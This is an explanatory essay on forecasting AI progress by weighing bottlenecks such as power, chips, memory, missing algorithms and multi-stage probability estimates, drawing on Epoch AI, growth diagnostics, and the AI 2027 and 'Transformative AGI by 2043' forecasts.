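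The 2024 analysis looks too optimistic about the share of this capacity that would go to one run. It assumed that a single company might hold a third of AI capacity and devote 80% of it to its largest run. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) adds that final training runs account for less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, with most of the rest going to experiments and unreleased models. If the United States has 100 gigawatts for AI in 2030, and the leading developer has a tenth of it and uses a quarter of that share for one run, the run would get 2.5 gigawatts, not 8, even though the total is more than three times what Epoch AI projected. Developers could choose to concentrate their power, so 8 gigawatts may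 still be feasible, but the limit would then depend on their priorities rather than the grid.

In 2025, Epoch AI found that leading chips were gaining 40% in efficiency a year, up from the 28% assumed in the original analysis. Over six years, the faster rate would allow training runs about 1.7 times larger. But Epoch also expected the length of runs to grow by only 10–20% a year, because developers don't want to spend many months on methods that may soon be out of date. At 10% growth, runs would be short enough to cancel the gain from efficiency.

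### Is power still the main limit?

By December 2025, Epoch AI's researchers had become less worried about power. Their *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) disputes the common view that a weak grid will hold back American AI. Fortune (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs had raised this danger. US power supply has barely grown in decades, which Epoch AI attributes to flat demand. A long shortage would normally have pushed up electricity prices, but they have hardly changed in twenty years after adjusting for inflation.

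Epoch AI then assumes that American AI will need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and looks for places to get it.

| Source of power | Potential | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | Over 200 GW of turbines from two manufacturers by 2030 | Many will go to other countries and other customers |
| Solar | 200 GW over five years at the 2024 rate of installation | Worth only about 40 GW to data centres |
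| Demand response | 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly use by 0.25% | Nobody has tried it on this scale |

Demand response means using less electricity when the grid is under most strain. Grids have to be big enough for the hottest afternoons, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to cut back during those peaks can use the spare capacity without waiting for a new power station.

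The argument relies mostly on cost. AI chips cost roughly ten times as much as the power for them. If a developer spends $10 billion on chips and $1 billion on power, tripling the price of power raises the total from $11 billion to $13 billion, an 18% increase. A company willing to buy the chips would probably pay the extra $2 billion. Epoch AI concludes that power problems will add "months — but not years" to construction times.

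Most of this apparent reversal of the 2024 ranking comes from one assumption. In 2024 Epoch AI assumed that power would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast, though it also noted that power might be easier to expand than chip production. In 2025 it assumed that supply would respond to what developers were willing to pay. Power therefore ranks high on the chance of binding first, since its limit under current plans can be the lowest, but low on expected delay, since it is relatively cheap to expand.

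Critics of this view mostly point to the grid connection. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* agrees that there is no shortage of energy as such but still calls the availability of electricity the primary bottleneck. The median power plant's wait for a connection has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Mytton's *AI's power problem* calls demand response by data centres "mostly unworkable". If this is right, it removes one of Epoch AI's three sources, the one that most directly shortens the wait for a connection.

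Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own power, usually from gas. Ostrovsky cites xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days this way. But IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* uses satellite tracking to show that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage. It adds that the power needs of AI data centres swing quickly and widely, which makes them hard to supply from a single plant. Anthropic was more worried than Epoch AI about the timing. It expected American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and thought the country's energy system was not equipped for such rapid growth.

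The growth of the past two years supports Epoch AI's view, since developers found far more power than its 2024 projection allowed for. Limits on power may still have had an effect, because construction might have gone faster with quick grid connections. A better test would be whether finished chips sit unused for lack of electricity, and for how long.

The answer also depends on the country, and a single worldwide ranking would hide the differences. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) takes the minimum of available power and available chips, much as Epoch AI did in 2024. It finds that the United States is short of power, while China is short of computing hardware because export controls cut it off from the best chips. Epoch AI also says that unlimited power would not make up for China's deficit in chips.

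### What the scale leaves out

The 2024 analysis estimates what developers could build if they were willing to pay, but leaves open whether they will be. The cluster for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In principle, money can be put on the same scale, because dividing a budget by the cost per operation gives a number of FLOP. This is difficult in practice because the budget for the next model depends on how well the last one sold. Epoch AI also cites investment as its reason for linking power with chips, so investment already affects the result even though it isn't listed as a separate limit.

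Money may be getting tighter. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow or use savings to keep spending at that rate. A study of Anthropic's plans in the same collection concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

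The ranking can also change depending on who pays for the training run. Epoch AI found that a national AI project that pooled the country's computing resources could complete a run of about the size forecast for 2030 by the end of 2027. Its yearly cost would be a smaller share of the economy than NASA's was during the Apollo programme. For such a project, chips would be a tighter limit than power, the reverse of the order in the 2024 analysis.

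Even a correct ranking in FLOP only applies to the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI's 2025 article notes that much model development no longer centres on one large run in one place. If progress now comes more from many smaller runs and experiments, latency hardly matters, and the total national power supply matters more than the supply to any one site.

A missing algorithm can't be placed on the scale. If nobody has a method for continual learning, a training run of any size would fail to produce the ability. A formula that takes the lowest of several limits would leave out the missing method, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. A forecaster whose target requires continual learning has to estimate separately the probability that someone finds a method, as in the invented forecast about office work.

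## Do other fields have established methods for finding the constraint that matters most?

Economists, factory managers, historians of technology and space engineers have all had to work out which of many shortages matters most, usually without a common unit like FLOP. The most developed of their methods is growth diagnostics, which comes from development economics, where the problem was also a long list of constraints without weights.

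### From a list of reforms to a diagnosis

In the 1990s many developing countries received much the same advice, including to open up to trade, privatise state companies and protect property rights. Some followed much of it and still grew slowly. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) criticises this "laundry-list approach", in which any reform is good and more reforms are better. A government has the political capital for only a few reforms at a time, so it needs to know which will help most.

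Starting with the worst-looking problem can achieve little or even do harm. Abolishing a country's very high taxes on foreign borrowing would achieve little if its businesses have nothing worth borrowing for. Reforms also interact. Cutting the tariff on steel would normally help an economy, but it could do harm if a high tariff protects carmakers, because cheap steel would draw even more money into an overprotected industry.

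Hausmann and colleagues therefore rank constraints by their shadow prices, meaning the direct gain from easing each one slightly. Side effects are less likely to cancel a large direct gain than a small one. Their model of growth is

growth = σ × [r × (1 − τ) − ρ],

where r is the return on investment, τ is the share of it that investors lose to taxes or expropriation, ρ is the interest rate they face, and σ measures how readily people postpone spending. Suppose r is 12%, τ is 25%, ρ is 5% and σ is 0.5. Growth is then 0.5 × (9% − 5%), or 2% a year. Halving the tax would raise it to 2.75%, and cutting the interest rate by two points would raise it to 3%.

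The parts of this formula become the branches of a decision tree. An analyst first checks whether investment is low because returns are poor or because finance is expensive. Returns may be poor because the country lacks roads or skilled workers, or because investors can't keep what they earn due to taxes, corruption or competitors who copy their ideas. Finance may be expensive because foreign lenders are wary, local banks are inefficient or domestic saving is too low. At each fork the analyst gathers evidence and drops the branches that don't fit it.

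### Brazil and El Salvador

Around the turn of the century, Brazil and El Salvador had both reformed a great deal but were growing slowly. Both also had low savings and little schooling, so a list of their problems would have looked much the same, but the evidence on prices differed between the two countries.

| Evidence | Brazil | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the 1990s, as a share of GDP | 20.8% | 17.4% |
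| Real lending rates in 2001, among 16 Latin American countries | Highest | Lowest |
| Foreign debt | 460% of exports in the late 1990s | Under 30% of GDP, with a good credit rating |
| Financial return to schooling | Among the highest in the region | Below the regional average |
| Diagnosis | Too little saving | Too few profitable things to invest in |

El Salvador also had something close to a natural experiment. Its citizens abroad began sending home far more money. If a lack of savings was holding investment back, this should have raised it, but investment hardly changed.

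Brazil had high taxes, poor infrastructure and insecure property rights, but Hausmann and colleagues don't treat any of them as a priority. Returns on investment were high despite these problems, and the country lacked the money to invest more. A better business climate would have raised private returns, r × (1 − τ), but it would also have made more firms compete for the same savings and pushed up interest rates, ρ, with little effect on growth. The World Bank had taken the opposite view in 2002 and stressed Brazil's investment climate. Growth diagnostics narrowed the disagreement to whether extra investment could be funded, but did not settle it.

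The Dominican Republic shows how a diagnosis of the main constraint can become outdated. Its economy grew fast for about a decade after modest reforms, helped by tourist resorts that provided their own security and infrastructure. Weak national institutions mattered little until a banking crisis in 2002, when they seem to have become the main constraint.

### Four tests of a binding constraint

The 2005 paper doesn't explain exactly how to choose between branches. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) provides four tests for doing so, which the table applies to electricity.

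| Test | What an analyst would hope to find if electricity is binding |
|---|---|
| Its shadow price is high | Firms would pay a lot for a little more power |
| Easing it moves the outcome | Investment picks up after a new power station opens |
| People work around it | Factories buy diesel generators |
| Those who need it least do best | Firms that use little power thrive, while heavy users struggle or stay away |

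In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani (2021) call the last test "camels and hippos". A desert has camels but no hippos because water is scarce.

The price test can contradict a simple count. The average worker in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker, but pay there didn't suggest a shortage of educated workers. Workers in Chiapas earned 35.8% less than people elsewhere with the same schooling and experience, and differences in school quality didn't explain the gap. If employers had badly needed educated staff, they would probably have paid more. Wages in Chiapas could be low at every level of schooling, though, so the extra pay for each additional year of school is a more direct test.

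Market prices can also mislead. Santos and Hani warn that prices mean little when a government caps them or suppliers ration what they sell. For example, electricity may have a low official price in a city with daily blackouts. McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, reviewed 55 studies that used growth diagnostics. More than 40% of the studies named electricity as a binding constraint, but high electricity prices were not a reliable sign of one. They also note that Tanzania's economy grew by over 7% a year when only 24% of its people had electricity. Growth raises demand for power, so a shortage may be a result of growth rather than a constraint on it.

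Since no test is decisive, the mindbook treats each result as evidence that should raise or lower a probability. *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) explains that the analyst starts with a prior belief and updates it according to how much more common a symptom is when the constraint binds. Suppose there is a 30% prior chance that an input is binding, and high prices are twice as common when it is binding as when it isn't. Seeing high prices raises the chance to 46%. If workarounds are four times as common when the input is binding, and independent of prices, seeing those too raises it to 77%. Analysts seldom do this arithmetic.

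Growth diagnostics mainly weights a constraint by how much relaxing it would help. Its Bayesian version also gives the chance that the constraint is binding now, which is close to the chance that it binds first.

### What critics say

Some practitioners doubt that the method ranks anything. According to a 2016 post that the Inter-American Development Bank republished from the Asian Development Blog, the method "seldom yields 'priorities'" because an analyst can show that almost any problem is a major constraint in some context.

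One approach is to limit the number of constraints a study names. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency, requires the countries it selects to analyse the constraints on their economic growth before it funds a programme. According to MCC's *Guidelines for the Constraints to Economic Growth Analysis*, past studies most often named three binding constraints, with an average of 3.5, and a country that names more bears a "substantial burden of proof". A limit forces people to prioritise, but they may still choose the wrong constraints.

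In *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach*, Felipe and Usui warn against applying the method indiscriminately. According to Lippolis, they object that it always treats more investment as the key to growth, when a country might gain more in the short term from using its existing investment better. They also question whether the branches of the tree are independent.

Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf point out that the price test misses a potential bottleneck when both the supply of an input and the demand for it are lacking. If a region has few engineers and no firms that would hire them, engineers' pay is low, so the test doesn't identify skills as a constraint. Yet skills would become a bottleneck as soon as the firms arrived. Francisco Rodríguez asks why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. His objection seems right, and in their own country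 reports the method's inventors often recommend working on several constraints.

Avinash Dixit suggested replacing the tree with a table of possible causes, their prior probabilities and the symptoms each would produce. The Mindbook concedes that this would be better in theory but keeps the tree because it is easier to understand. Its general reply to critics is that growth diagnostics is a tool for reasoning, not a recipe. That is fair, but it means two competent analysts can apply the method to the same country and disagree.

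### Is memory holding back AI in 2026?

The 2026 memory chip shortage is a good case for the four tests because memory has a price. DRAM is the working memory that holds data while a processor uses it. AI chips need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all advanced memory, and they have shifted supply from ordinary computers to AI. Suppose the target is how much AI computing power grows over the next year.

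Memory clearly passes the price test for buyers in general. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate from the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose only about 4%. Revenue per unit shipped was therefore about 4.5 times as high (4.69 ÷ 1.04). A shift towards more expensive kinds of memory could explain part of this, but unchanged products cost more too. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, says the chip's price had more than doubled in a year and set a record for the nineteenth month in a row.

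The price may even understate the scarcity. *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026* (Han, 2026) reported in July that buyers were also waiting longer for deliveries. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) quotes the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, who predicts that in 2027 "even money can't buy goods" and that supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028. An analyst firm quoted in TechRadar's *'The memory chip market is heading toward a severe shortage'* also thinks 2027 could be far worse. Team Group sells memory and has an interest in customers expecting a shortage, so the longer delivery times are better evidence than its prediction.

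A determined AI developer might still pay the higher price for memory. If we assume memory made up a tenth of the cost of an AI data centre before the shortage, a rise to 4.5 times the earlier price would add 35% to the total, about twice the effect of tripling the price of power in Epoch AI's example. Developers with long-term contracts may have avoided much of the increase.

We can't yet test whether easing the memory shortage changes the outcome, because nobody has eased it. As the shortage tightened, with nineteen monthly records in a row going back to April 2025, Epoch AI's figures showed no obvious slowdown in AI chip sales. That is only a hint, because sales might have grown faster with plentiful memory. New factories will allow a better test. If AI chip sales accelerate when the factories open, memory was holding AI back, but if the only change is cheaper laptops, it was mostly holding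 back laptops. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility that the industry will end up with too much capacity, which could remove the bottleneck suddenly.

Workarounds provide partial support. In October 2025 OpenAI announced preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which suggests that OpenAI thought it worth dealing directly with memory makers. Efforts to use less memory are harder to interpret. In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a new design that cut by 93% the memory needed to store the earlier text a model consults as it writes, which is a large use of memory. That was almost a year before the run of record prices, so it can't have been a response to them. Applying the test properly requires evidence that such efforts have grown since the shortage began.

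Under the camels and hippos test, those who need less of a binding input should fare better than those who need more. Memory fails this test as a constraint on AI when the comparison is across industries. AI data centres are among the heaviest users of memory and are getting it, while laptop buyers, who need far less, are going short. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reports that graphics cards have "soared in price". A comparison within AI would be fairer, because rich buyers can get memory even when it is scarce. Groq and Cerebras make AI chips that rely heavily on memory built into the processor. If memory is binding, these chips should be gaining customers from those that need high-bandwidth memory. But customers also buy them for their speed, so a forecaster would have to separate the two motives.

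The tests show that memory is scarce and expensive, but not that it limits the growth of AI more than power or money does. Its price alone is not enough reason for a forecaster to rank it as the top bottleneck.

### Bottlenecks in a factory

Eliyahu Goldratt popularised the theory of constraints in *The Goal*, a 1984 novel about a failing factory. His procedure has five steps. A manager finds the constraint, often the machine with the longest queue of unfinished work, and gets as much as possible out of it without spending more. The manager then sets everything else to work at the constraint's pace. If that isn't enough, the manager buys more capacity for the constraint. Once the constraint has moved elsewhere, the manager starts again.

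A Microsoft team that maintained internal software began using these ideas in 2004, when change requests took around five months. The manager, Dragos Dumitriu, and a colleague, David Anderson, concluded that the developers were the constraint and that they spent about a third of their time estimating the size of future requests. The team stopped making the estimates, accepted new work only as fast as the developers could do it, and later moved someone from testing to development. Requests eventually took about two weeks. Most of the early improvement came without hiring anyone, so a forecaster who assumes that easing a bottleneck means buying more of the input would miss it.

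The theory of constraints gives the increase in output from relaxing a constraint. It assumes the minimum rule, under which the slowest step limits the whole system's output, so saving time at any other step adds nothing. An AI laboratory could apply the theory by checking whether experiments are queuing for chips or chips are idle for lack of experiments, but outsiders can rarely see this.

### Reverse salients

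In *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of how electricity networks grew, the historian Thomas Hughes compared a developing technology to an advancing army whose front line bulges forward in some places and lags in others. He used the term "reverse salient" for a part of the technology that has fallen behind and holds up the rest. Engineers find the reverse salient, restate it as a set of problems they can solve, and concentrate on those.

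For Thomas Edison, one reverse salient was the cost of copper wire. A lamp that runs at twice the voltage needs half the current for the same power. Because the heat lost in a wire depends on the square of the current, the wire can have a quarter of the cross-sectional area for the same loss. Edison therefore looked for a filament with high resistance, which could run at a higher voltage. His direct-current system still couldn't send power economically over long distances. Engineers removed that bottleneck by replacing direct current with a rival system, alternating current.

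Hughes's method identifies the part that is binding now, which corresponds to the chance of binding first, but it doesn't put a number on that chance. It also depends on hindsight, since a lagging part is easiest to recognise after someone has fixed it. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, applied the idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, *The Shape of AI*. He argues that a single weakness can make a whole job look impossible for AI, and that AI can jump forward when laboratories fix it. For example, better image generation suddenly made AI much better at producing presentations. Mollick offers the idea as a way of spotting what may change next and doesn't assign weights.

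### Readiness and difficulty

NASA rates technologies on a scale of nine readiness levels. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the technology has worked on real missions. In 1999 the US General Accounting Office used the scale to compare development programmes. The Comanche helicopter started with important technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its development cost roughly doubled. Jaguar's voice controls for cars started at level 8, and their development stayed within budget and on schedule.

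Readiness measures how far a technology has come, not how hard the remaining work will be. Of two technologies at level 3, one might need a year of routine engineering and the other a new branch of physics. John Mankins of NASA therefore proposed a separate scale of research difficulty in 1998. It has five grades, each with a probability that a normal research effort will succeed: 99% for very low difficulty, then 90%, 80%, 50%, and about 20% for anything that needs a fundamental breakthrough.

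Mankins's percentages supply the probability needed to calculate an expected delay, but not the length of the delay. They would also improve on grades like Khoja and Hiscott's "standard breakthrough", which have no probabilities. However, the percentages are conventions rather than success rates counted from past projects, so the 20% isn't evidence of how likely a continual learning effort is to succeed.

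*Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Emilia Gómez and José Hernández-Orallo, 2021) applies readiness levels to AI. It rates technologies such as machine translation and self-driving cars on increasingly general versions of the same task. Readiness falls as the required generality rises. Rating each version separately avoids the common mistake of treating a narrow product's success as proof that the general ability is almost ready.

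### Why the methods are harder to use on AI

AI's bottlenecks can change faster than an analyst can diagnose them. MCC allows roughly six months for a study of a national economy, where the same constraint may last a decade. Six months before Claude users began hitting their limits in late March, a study of AI might have focused on something else. A forecaster could instead track a few indicators every month, such as delivery times for memory and the number of finished chips waiting for power, and reconsider the ranking when one of them changes sharply.

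Prices also mainly reflect current conditions. The price of memory in November 2026 depends on what buyers want now and expect to need soon, so it is very weak evidence of which input will be scarce in 2032. Long-term contracts add information about a few more years at most. Aghion and Durlauf's blind spot makes this worse, because an input may be cheap today only because another bottleneck prevents anyone from using it. Detailed records of year-long office projects might sell for little while models can't learn from them, and for much more once they can.

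Two of the four tests can't be applied to a missing idea, because it has no market price and nobody can observe what happens when its supply rises by 10%. The other two still work surprisingly well. Developers already work around the lack of continual learning by giving models separate stores of notes, which suggests that the gap hinders them. The camels and hippos test looks for better results in activities that depend less on the missing input, and AI does succeed with proofs but struggle with video editing. Proofs are also much easier to check automatically than edited videos, though, so the lack of continual learning may not explain the whole difference.

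Both tests assess how much the missing idea hinders work today. They can't be used to predict when someone will find it, because the workarounds would look the same whether that happened next month or in 2045.

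## Can each bottleneck be given a probability or a delay?

A missing idea can't be measured in dollars or FLOP, but a forecaster can estimate the probability that someone will find it by a certain date, or how long the search will take. Either measure also works for power stations, robots and wars, so a forecaster can apply it to a whole list of bottlenecks, then multiply the probabilities or add up the delays. The result can be badly wrong in either direction if the bottlenecks are connected in ways the calculation doesn't account for.

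### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) list ten things that must all go right for AI to be able to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, and be in large-scale use, by 2043. They estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the ten estimates. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by that date at about 10% to 45%.

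| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI, such as early AGIs advising a halt | 90% | 0.67% |
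| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Running costs reduce the overall probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on 2023 hardware. Costs therefore have to fall about 100,000-fold. Better chips will probably cut them only by a factor of ten or a hundred, so most of the saving has to come from AI that needs far less computing than a brain. Nobody knows how much it will need, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spread their probability evenly over ten possibilities, from a tiny fraction of a brain's computing to many thousands of times as much. Combining this with their forecast for chips gives a 16% chance that costs fall far enough. That figure seems to leave out the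 combinations that cost almost exactly $25 an hour. Counting them would raise it to about 25%, and the final probability to about 0.6%.

The step for chips and power shows how to handle two linked bottlenecks. If AGI turns out to need few chips, it will need little power too, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take seven possible sizes of need, work out the chance of meeting both needs at each size, and average the results. This gives a 46% chance of having enough of both. Multiplying the separate probabilities, 51% for chips and 57% for power, would give 29%.

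### What has happened since 2023

The learning step has been partly tested. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that AI might learn complex jobs slowly, because people take 20 to 30 years to learn them, mostly by trying things in the real world one after another. An AI chef who adjusts the recipe after every soufflé can't get through a hundred any faster than a human chef. But in mathematics, AI went from GPT-4 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in under four years. This is consistent with their view, because they expected faster progress in areas that are easy to simulate, and in mathematics a computer can check a proof and an AI can attempt thousands at once. The harder cases are jobs like the video editing that Patel says GPT-6 can't do.

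Costs look lower than the brain comparison suggests, at least for work that AI can already do. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, read METR's data as showing that AI systems did the typical software task in METR's tests at about one-thirtieth of the human cost. But the step requires low costs for nearly all work, including tasks that AI can't yet do.

Power for AI has grown quickly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 95% chance that the world could supply AGI with the output of ten one-gigawatt power plants, and a 67% chance for a hundred. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips already accounted for about 30 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2025. If we therefore raise the chances of supplying a hundred plants and the matching number of chips to 90% each, the probability of the whole step rises only from 46% to 52%, because the cases that need a thousand plants or more still look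 very hard.

None of the derailments has happened so far. If the risks of war, pandemic and depression were spread evenly over the years to 2043, the chance of avoiding all three would have risen from 60% to about 66% by now. The rise should be smaller than that, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war and engineered pandemics to become more likely as AGI approaches. The robot step remains almost untested. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that AGI would need about 40 million new robots a year to do a tenth of the world's work, and nobody makes general-purpose robots at close to that scale.

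### The multiple-stage fallacy

Many critics of the 0.4% object to the method more than to any one number. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages, giving him a 50% chance of passing each, and multiplying. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction market prices implied 74%. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this case to warn against multiplying stage probabilities at all.

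Yudkowsky thinks the main fault is that people don't make the later probabilities truly conditional on the earlier stages. A candidate who has won a string of primaries is stronger than anyone thought the previous August, so their chance of passing the next stage is above 50%. Even people who know to condition on earlier stages find it hard to imagine being that surprised. People also forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. And they prefer to give each stage a middling probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages. The unpacking experiments found a related effect, in which people's judgments changed with how a list was divided.

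A small bias in each of ten steps has a large effect on the overall probability. If all ten steps were equally likely, a probability of 58% for each would give the paper's 0.4%, 79% would give about 10%, and 93% would give about 50%. So a forecaster who instinctively avoids figures above 90% will almost never reach a high overall probability.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply to this objection in the paper. They say their steps are general enough to cover many routes to AGI and their estimates are conditional. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's, but would also face more regulation and a greater risk of war. When they apply the same framework to 2100, they get 41%, because most steps become much easier with more time and the need for fast learning disappears. Sanders has since offered a rough guess of 3% for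 2053.

The result for 2100 is a good answer to the objection that a long list of steps always produces a tiny probability, but it is a weaker defence of the conditioning, which has to be checked one step at a time. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a commenter did this for war. The commenter argued that much of the 30% risk comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, but that the previous step assumes the world has massively expanded chip production, in which case less of it would probably be in Taiwan. One author called this "a great criticism" and accepted that the 30% might be too high. Halving it would raise the final answer only from 0.40% to 0.49%, which is still below 1%. Several mistakes of the same kind in the first five steps, which the commenter regards as aspects of a single trend, would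 raise it above 1%.

The same commenter tried to put alternative routes back in. If events such as wars and depressions can push AI off track, then equally extreme events, such as an economic boom, might push it back on. The paper implies a 1% chance of being on track and a 38% chance of then avoiding every derailment. The commenter added three possible "rerailments" with a 5% chance each, which makes the chance of at least one about 14%. The total is then

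0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 14%.

This is more than 30 times the original answer, and nearly all of it comes from the three invented figures of 5%. As the commenter admits, a world that isn't on track may be decades behind, so derailing AI is much easier than getting it back on track. Even so, three routes at 1% each would give about 3%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* needs to rule out unlikely shortcuts almost completely to justify its title.

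Listing alternative routes can also inflate a forecast. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy. Someone lists many ways for an event to happen and gives each a modest chance. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one works.

It is too early to conclude that multiplying stages is usually a mistake. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) will work, and that forecast can't be scored yet. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), asking for more examples and pointing out that businesses routinely use the method. A company that wants to know how many visitors to its website will buy something estimates the share who pass each stage, which works much better than guessing the total. But the company can measure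 those shares from thousands of earlier visitors, and forecasters have no comparable record of attempts to build AGI.

In the invented forecast about office work, the chance of meeting all three conditions was 28% if they were independent. If they were as closely linked as possible, it was 50%, the same as the chance of continual learning alone. Suppose someone adds two more conditions at 90% each, that the system is cheap enough to run and that employers are allowed to use it. The joint chance falls to about 23% if all five conditions are independent. It stays at 50% if they are as closely linked as possible, because both new conditions are then met whenever continual learning is achieved.

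Whether the fall to 23% is an improvement depends on what the first three figures already covered. If the forecaster had forgotten about permission, 28% was too high. But a system with plenty of power is more likely to be cheap, so the chance of low costs given enough power may be closer to 98% than 90%. Using 98% for costs and 90% for permission gives about 25%.

### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

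Lifland and Jurkovic estimate delays instead. They published their forecast in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in 2027. They forecast when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

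The "benchmarks and gaps" model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks, and counts the benchmark as solved when an AI beats about 95% of human attempts. A curve fitted to past scores reaches that level in 2026. The model then lists what such an AI would still lack and estimates how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

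| Gap | Lifland, median months (80% range) | Jurkovic, median | FutureSearch, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large and complex codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
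| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Estimating a delay for each gap is much more informative than listing the gaps without weights. FutureSearch expects the first gap to close sooner than the other forecasters do, but its total is still the longest. It disagrees most with Lifland about work without ready-made tests, which accounts for 12 of the 32 months by which its total exceeds Lifland's.

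The model starts from the sums, then assumes that AI will speed up AI research before the last gap closes and allows for delays in adoption. The resulting median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then moved their dates one or two years later to allow for events outside the model. FutureSearch warns in its commentary, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

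The gaps can be added because each milestone includes the previous one and adds a further difficulty, so an AI can't reach the fifth before the fourth. But engineers may well work on all the gaps at the same time, so each estimate must cover only the time that remains after the previous milestone, just as each probability in a product must assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Lifland and Jurkovic, for example, allow little more than a month for connected projects because the skills overlap with those for long tasks and large codebases. A forecaster who gave the full time for each skill would count the shared work twice.

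Correlations between the gaps mostly affect the range of possible dates. The gaps would total about six months if each were at the bottom of Lifland's range, and nearly 25 years if each were at the top. Independent gaps would rarely all be short or all be long, so much of the uncertainty would cancel out. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that the gaps tend to be long or short together, which makes very early and very late dates more likely.

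The extra stages Yudkowsky warns about make an outcome look less likely, while a missing gap makes AI look closer than it is. One objection in *Comments on AI 2027* is that forecasters are poor at seeing what a job requires, so new gaps appear once AI has crossed the old ones. A reply in the same discussion is that it was clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave a long way to go. The "anything else" row is meant to cover such unforeseen gaps. Lifland gives it 5.5 months and FutureSearch nearly 15, and there is little evidence to favor either estimate.

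### How the model changed

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous critic titotal (2025) objected that the forecast's curves don't fit past data well. Much of the dispute is about the assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon will be easier than the one before.

This assumption matters so much because it limits the total time, however many doublings are needed. In a companion model that relies on time horizons alone, Lifland and Jurkovic start from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They give a 40–45% chance that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last. In that case, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which can never exceed 45.

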